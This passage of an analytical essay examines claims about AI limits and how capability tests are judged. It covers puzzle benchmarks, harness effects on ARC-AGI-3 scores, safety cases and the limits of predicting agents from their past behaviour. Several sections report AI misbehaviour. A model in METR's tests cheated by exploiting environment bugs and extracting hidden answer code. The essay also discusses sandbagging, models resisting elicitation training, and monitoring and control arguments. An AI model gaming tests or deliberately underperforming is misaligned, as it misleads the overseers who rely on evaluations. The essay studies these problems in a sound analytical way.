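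These two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, published a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have meant only about 9% on the rest.

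### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used controlled tests to compare models that reason at length with similar models that don't. They used four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step, for example by adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning models ultimately had the same "fundamental limitations" as the others.

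A reply appeared within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three main objections:

- **Some answers were too long to write out.** A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, that is some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000.
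- **Some puzzles had no solution.** One asked the models to take pairs of people across a river under certain rules, in a boat that holds three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, so nobody could have passed.
- **The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.** The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one follows a simple rule. A river crossing takes fewer moves, but finding them can require trying many alternatives.

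The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The first explains less than it seems to, because a ten-disc tower takes only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is too few for the output limit to cause a failure. Occasional slips might explain a failure on a tower that small, since a model that gets each move right with a probability of 0.999 would complete all 1,023 only about 36% of the time. Such slips are a real weakness, because an ordinary computer program can carry out the procedure perfectly, but they don't show that the models can't reason. The reply recommends tests that separate understanding a procedure from carrying out every step.

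Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes more than a million moves, without error. They had language models work out one move at a time and vote on each. The voting is part of the harness, so this result is little evidence of what one model can do in one long answer. But it shows that the limit in the Apple tests doesn't apply to every system built from such models.

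### Claims that have held or remain open

Some tasks are still hard for AI. When OSWorld 2.0, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, appeared in June 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. This shows that agents could not yet do such work reliably, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 started at 3.0%, so a low score at launch is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do a year later.

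Another test bears on the claim that language models would never do the work of AI researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they suggest that carrying out experiments and producing research that experts accept are separate abilities, and that the agents had only the first.

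LeCun still thinks that language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence, though he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss three limits he sees:

- **Prediction in detail.** Language models predict every token. This works for text because there is a finite list of words to choose from, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants systems that ignore unpredictable details, as the gas law ignores the positions of molecules.
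- **Planning.** A system with a model of the world could predict the result of each possible action and search for a sequence that reaches its goal. A pure language model, he says, contains no such search.
- **Coverage.** Developers improve models by training them on experts' answers, but there are infinitely many questions. A model that seems brilliant can suddenly fail on a simple question of a kind that its training didn't cover.

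He accepts that some systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to choose the best, but says that these are "no longer pure LLMs". That makes the argument about planning easier to defend but less useful, because the limits of pure language models don't show what a product can do if it also searches, uses tools or learns from checked answers. LeCun's claims about physical skills are easier to test. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun* (2024), he said that machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours, or learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. He was describing the machines of 2024, and a demonstration could show that a later machine can do either.

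The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and need to be combined with systems that handle explicit symbols and rules. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* accuses him of often saying that language models can never do something, only for the next version to do it. But in 2022 he also offered a bet with a deadline, listing five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including understanding a film well enough to answer questions about it and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The deadline hasn't passed. If a language model succeeds by writing and running programs, he can reasonably count that as support for combining networks with symbols, just as LeCun can say that a model with added search is no longer a pure language model.

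### What the record can prove

These cases are a selected group, so they don't show how often such claims are wrong. People remember Dreyfus because Deep Blue won, just as they remember Clarke's examples of bad forecasts because the machines flew. Hard tests are selected too, since their designers look for problems that current models fail, which makes the first scores low.

Claims that AI will never do something make the record even more lopsided. One success refutes such a claim, but no number of failures can confirm it, so a list of these claims will contain only refuted and open cases unless some come with proofs. Claims with deadlines are fairer to both sides because they can turn out right. Even then, a good score may not reflect any knowledge of AI. If three quarters of promised advances fail to arrive on time, someone who always says "not by then" will be right 75% of the time.

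Developers also change their systems after a claim appears, sometimes because of it. They may release a model that reasons for longer, or train one on puzzles like those the older model failed. If the new model succeeds, that refutes a claim about everything people could build from such models, but not a "cannot as built" claim about the older model.

A high score can also come from *contamination*, which means that test questions or their answers got into the training data. Suppose a model knows a fraction c of the answers by heart and gets a fraction a of the other questions right. Its score is then

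score = c + (1 − c) × a.

If the best models of 2026 were no better at new puzzles than those of May 2025, they would solve only 3% of them. They could then have scored 92.5% only if about 92% of the test puzzles had leaked. A leak that large is unlikely because the scored puzzles are not public, but a smaller one could still have raised the score by a few points.

Even if no test material leaked, a score may not show the ability that the critic denied. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 can solve new ones of the same type, but it might fail on a new type, and solving new types is closer to what Chollet had in mind. FrontierMath supplies the problem and checks the final answer, whereas a mathematician also has to choose a problem and convince other people that the solution is right. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at something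 like this additional work.

### Which premise failed most often?

The table shows how the main claims have turned out as of October 2026. One is that no pure language model would ever complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, which some people in the field still argued in 2020, according to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*.

| Claim | Result | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can play chess only to a small extent | False | Requirement |
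| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can't handle everyday language | False for translation and conversation | Bound |
| Some researchers, 2020: no pure language model will complete "Three plus five equals" | False | Bound |
| LeCun, 2022: no model will learn from text that an object moves with a pushed table | False | Bound |
| Chollet, 2024: language models can't solve novel problems | False if o3 and its successors count as language models | Bound |
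| Apple researchers, 2025: reasoning models have fundamental limitations | Disputed | None shown false, but the bound lacks support |
| Marcus, 2022: five things AI won't be able to do in 2029 | Open | – |
| LeCun: training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence | Open | – |

The bound premise failed most often. In most of these cases, the critic was right that existing systems did badly, but then treated their performance as a limit on a much larger class of systems. A bound on language models has to cover every set of weights that training could produce, including those of future models, but the evidence came from the few models that people could test at the time.

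## What can tests show when the internals are unknown?

People judge each other from tests without knowing what goes on inside. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and a pass leads to a licence that lasts for decades, even though the examiner doesn't know how the driver's brain controls the car. Surgeons face longer examinations after years of supervised operations, but nobody studies their brains either. Tests like these work fairly well for people. Whether machines can reasonably be judged in the same way depends on why short tests are enough for people.

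### What a driving test relies on

A 40-minute driving test shows very little by itself. If a driver makes serious mistakes at random, at an average rate of r per minute, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−rt). A driver who averages one serious mistake every 13 minutes (r ≈ 0.075) has about a 5% chance of completing the test without one. A driver who averages one every half hour would pass about a quarter of the time.

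Examiners can accept such a short test because they already know a lot about the candidates. Every candidate has human eyes and reflexes, doesn't want to crash, and has spent at least 16 years or so learning how children, dogs and bicycles move. Someone who can join a busy road can nearly always recognise a man carrying a ladder, so the test doesn't have to include one. It only has to check what varies between candidates, which is whether they have learned to drive. A weaker, statistical version of Davies and Russell's determination rule fits this case, since being human and passing the test together make safe driving likely but not certain.

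A self-driving car doesn't share this background. It might park perfectly but fail to recognise the man with the ladder, and we can't infer from experience with human drivers how often a machine would do both. Without other knowledge, we have to rely on statistics. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles people drive. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would need about 250 million miles of driving without a death.

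Some knowledge carries over from one machine to another. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, so if earlier models that did well on a test also did well in use, the next one probably will too. Language models also learn from human writing, and some of their abilities go together as they do in people. But there are strange exceptions. A pupil who can explain how to carry the 1 usually adds that way, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation and used another method.

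Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, identifies a problem he calls the *transferability assumption*: people assume that performance on a benchmark justifies a conclusion about a broader ability. He thinks developers make the problem worse when they optimise for a benchmark, because people then start to define the ability by the benchmark. He proposes working out which mechanism the ability requires and treating the test as invalid if a system without that mechanism could pass.

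This is too strict for many purposes. Someone who needs a letter translated doesn't care which mechanism produced the translation, and critics have often been wrong about which mechanism a task requires, as they were about birds. The mechanism matters more when we want to predict what a system will do outside the test. Kalaitzidis says we should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as his criteria do.

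### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most English speakers get lost in the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died," though it only applies an ordinary rule twice. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. They knew the rule but ran out of memory when they first tried to apply it.

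The pencil is a simple form of elicitation. For a language model, elicitation may mean rewording the request, showing it worked examples, allowing it more tokens, giving it tools through a harness, or training it further on the task. Training can add an ability the model lacked. Success after long training therefore shows what developers could make the model do, which may be what matters for safety, but doesn't show what the model could do without that training.

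### How much does a failure tell us?

Suppose we think there is a 0.5 probability that a system has some ability, and we give it a test. If the ability is present, the test reveals it with probability s. If the ability is absent, the system always fails. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the ability is present after a failure is

P(present | failure) = 0.5(1 − s) / [0.5(1 − s) + 0.5] = (1 − s)/(2 − s).

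If the testers are good at elicitation and s is 0.9, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. If s is only 0.5, it is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The same failure is therefore much stronger evidence when elicitation is good.

Repeating a poor test helps only if the failures are independent. With s at 0.5, three independent failures would lower the probability that the system has the ability to 0.11. But failures often have a common cause, such as a harness that garbles every answer. If there is a 20% chance that something in the set-up hides the ability completely, that probability can't fall below 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, however many times the system fails. Changing the set-up would then be more informative than running the same test again.

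Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a success much less. Suppose a system without the ability passes 5% of the time, by luck or by a trick. After a pass, the probability that the ability is present is about 0.95 if s is 0.9, and about 0.91 if s is 0.5.

In practice testers don't know the value of s, but they can estimate it by running the test on systems that they know have the ability, much as Hutchinson and Garcia tried their muscle model on a chicken before they applied it to *Tyrannosaurus*. The less those systems resemble the new one, the less reliable the estimate is.

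### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

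| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same throughout, but someone who tested it only in the Standard harness at low effort might have concluded that it was bad at learning new games.

OpenAI had already found a likely reason while studying Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an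 interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also support this explanation.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Neither score is definitive, and comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many news reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison.

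Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 may be a more extreme case. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% in the official one. The claim comes from the harness's maker, so it needs an independent check. If it is right, the official score was very weak evidence that Opus 5 couldn't learn the games.

Even a score near 100% leaves open whether a system would do as well on tasks unlike the test. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few moves. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

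### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also pass a test in a way that the testers didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

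In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended mostly on what METR did with such attempts:

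| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

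METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but this can underestimate ability, because a system that exploits a loophole may have been able to do the task without it. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do, though finding the loophole may be a worrying ability in its own right. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom.

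METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So, as in a driving test, the test contributed less to the conclusion than background knowledge did, but METR has much less background knowledge than a driving examiner. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, though METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

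### Arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapt the idea to AI. Their simplest kind of safety case is an *inability argument*, in which the claim is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.

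Nobody can safely test this by asking a model to attempt a catastrophe. Developers therefore use *proxy tasks*, harmless tasks meant to be within reach of any model that could do the dangerous thing. To see whether a model could earn money online and spread, for example, they might ask it to set up an account on a website for paid work. Clymer and colleagues list six claims that such an argument needs. Most of them support one of three premises:

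1. **Membership premise:** the system in use remains one that the tests cover, even as it learns or people modify it.
2. **Bound premise:** no such system can do the proxy tasks, even after training on them.
3. **Requirement premise:** every realistic way of causing a catastrophe takes at least the abilities that the proxy tasks need.

The bound premise depends on how well the tests bring out the model's abilities. A model that fails the proxy tasks may only need a better prompt, and a more advanced model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on examples of people doing the proxy tasks. This can still fail to bring out an ability if there are too few examples, or if the model can do the task only by a method that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and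 colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when such training is reliable.

To support the requirement premise, developers use a *red team*, a group that looks for ways in which the model or its users could cause harm. The red team won't find every way to cause harm, and it probably won't find the best harness for each task, but it has to be about as good at finding these as the people who might misuse the model. The membership premise is hardest to defend if the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model further and the developer can't withdraw it.

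A safety margin helps with all three premises. Testers can give the model easier and easier versions of a dangerous task until it succeeds. If it manages only a very easy version, a better prompt or harness probably won't enable it to do the original task. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Without such a margin, failed tests have to be extremely reliable. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If we assume, pessimistically, that any system with the dangerous ability would cause a catastrophe, and that the probability of the ability being present is 0.5 before testing, then a single failed test is enough only if the test would have revealed the ability with a probability of about 0.999. The 0.9 in the earlier example is far too low.

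Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong for weak models but won't work for much longer as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They expect developers to move on to *control arguments*, in which the developer argues that restrictions and monitoring would prevent a capable model from causing a catastrophe.

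### How recent reports argue

Some evaluations are still based on what a model is too weak to do. In an earlier evaluation, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. The argument worked because the model was still far from being able to automate AI research or spread by itself.

Anthropic had more difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model, says that Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out a higher level of autonomy, which Anthropic calls ASL-4 (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). According to a critical forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic then based its judgement on autonomy mainly on a survey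 of 16 employees. Once a model passes the proxy tasks, developers can no longer use them to show that it is safe, though passing doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because the proxies may be far easier than the real tasks they stand in for.

Anthropic's later reports rely partly on comparisons between models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions).

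This kind of comparison saves work, but a model that is worse overall can still be better at one dangerous task. Any mistake in the assessment of the older model also carries over to the newer one. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the Opus 5 report, thezvi finds the comparison sensible but complains that Opus 5 has saturated the autonomy tests and that Anthropic is relying on impressions.

For their strongest models, developers increasingly rely on safeguards instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Blocking these tasks would make little sense if the model couldn't do them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company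 strengthened its monitoring, alignment and containment in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability.

Once developers rely on safeguards, they need to know what a capable model will do as well as what it can do, including in situations their tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model designed for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring.

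### What past behaviour implies about new situations

How much can we work out about a system's choices in a new situation if we have only watched it in old ones? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this mathematically, under three main assumptions:

- **World model.** The system acts as if it had a model of what causes what in its surroundings.
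- **Grounding.** In the familiar environment, this model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each possible decision.
- **Maximisation.** The system chooses whichever decision has the best expected result according to its model, and observers can measure how good the results are.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give some support for the first assumption in *General agents contain world models*. They argue that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That doesn't show that the agent always chooses the best option according to the model.

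Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five kinds of patient, all equally common, and nobody can tell which kind a patient is. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers on A? | Recovers on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
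| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Suppose the hospital now gives every patient a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. Kinds 1 and 4 were already at that level, so at least 20% of all patients will recover on A and at least 40% on B. But nobody has seen kinds 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, and the old data are consistent with any result for them. The recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% on A, and from 40% to 100% on B.

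In the old environment, B helped 60% of patients and A helped 40%, so the AI preferred B. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the old data perfectly. One predicts that, with the second drug, A will help 20% of patients and B 80%. The other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model would stay with B, and an AI with the second would switch to A, but an observer could not work out which model the AI has from any amount of data from the old environment.

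An observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than another decision's worst possible result. Let p be the share of patients who were already at level 1. Let a be the share of all patients who were at level 1 and recovered on A, and b the same share for B. We can then be sure that the AI won't choose A exactly when

b > a + (1 − p).

In the example, b is 0.4 and a + (1 − p) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with a at 0.3 and b at 0.6, A could help at most 40% of patients and B at least 60%, so the AI would not choose A. Since b can't be larger than p, this simple version of the test can rule out an option only if the new condition already applied to more than half of the old cases.

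Observers can predict even less when they and the AI know that something will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour then rules out any decision. Prediction is easier if observers have watched the AI in several different environments or have data about the new one, such as the share of patients with each level of blood pressure.

Real systems will not meet the assumptions exactly, and loosening them widens the range of possible choices. Under the original assumptions, B could fall behind A in the example by at most 40 percentage points. If the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, B could fall behind by up to 55 points. The AI might also have learned to pursue a substitute for recovery, such as a test result. If the substitute indicates success for at least 90% of the patients who recover, the limit becomes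 64 points. If nobody knows how the substitute relates to recovery, past behaviour again gives no information about what the AI will choose.

These limits apply to an observer who treats every world model that fits the data as possible. Someone who knows more can rule some of them out. Bellot and colleagues show, for example, that knowing some of the causal links between factors narrows the range. A driving examiner who has seen a candidate drive only on dry roads can still expect her to slow down on ice, because almost everyone who has walked on ice knows that it is slippery. For an AI system, somebody needs evidence from its training, its internals or its behaviour on ice that it has learned this too.
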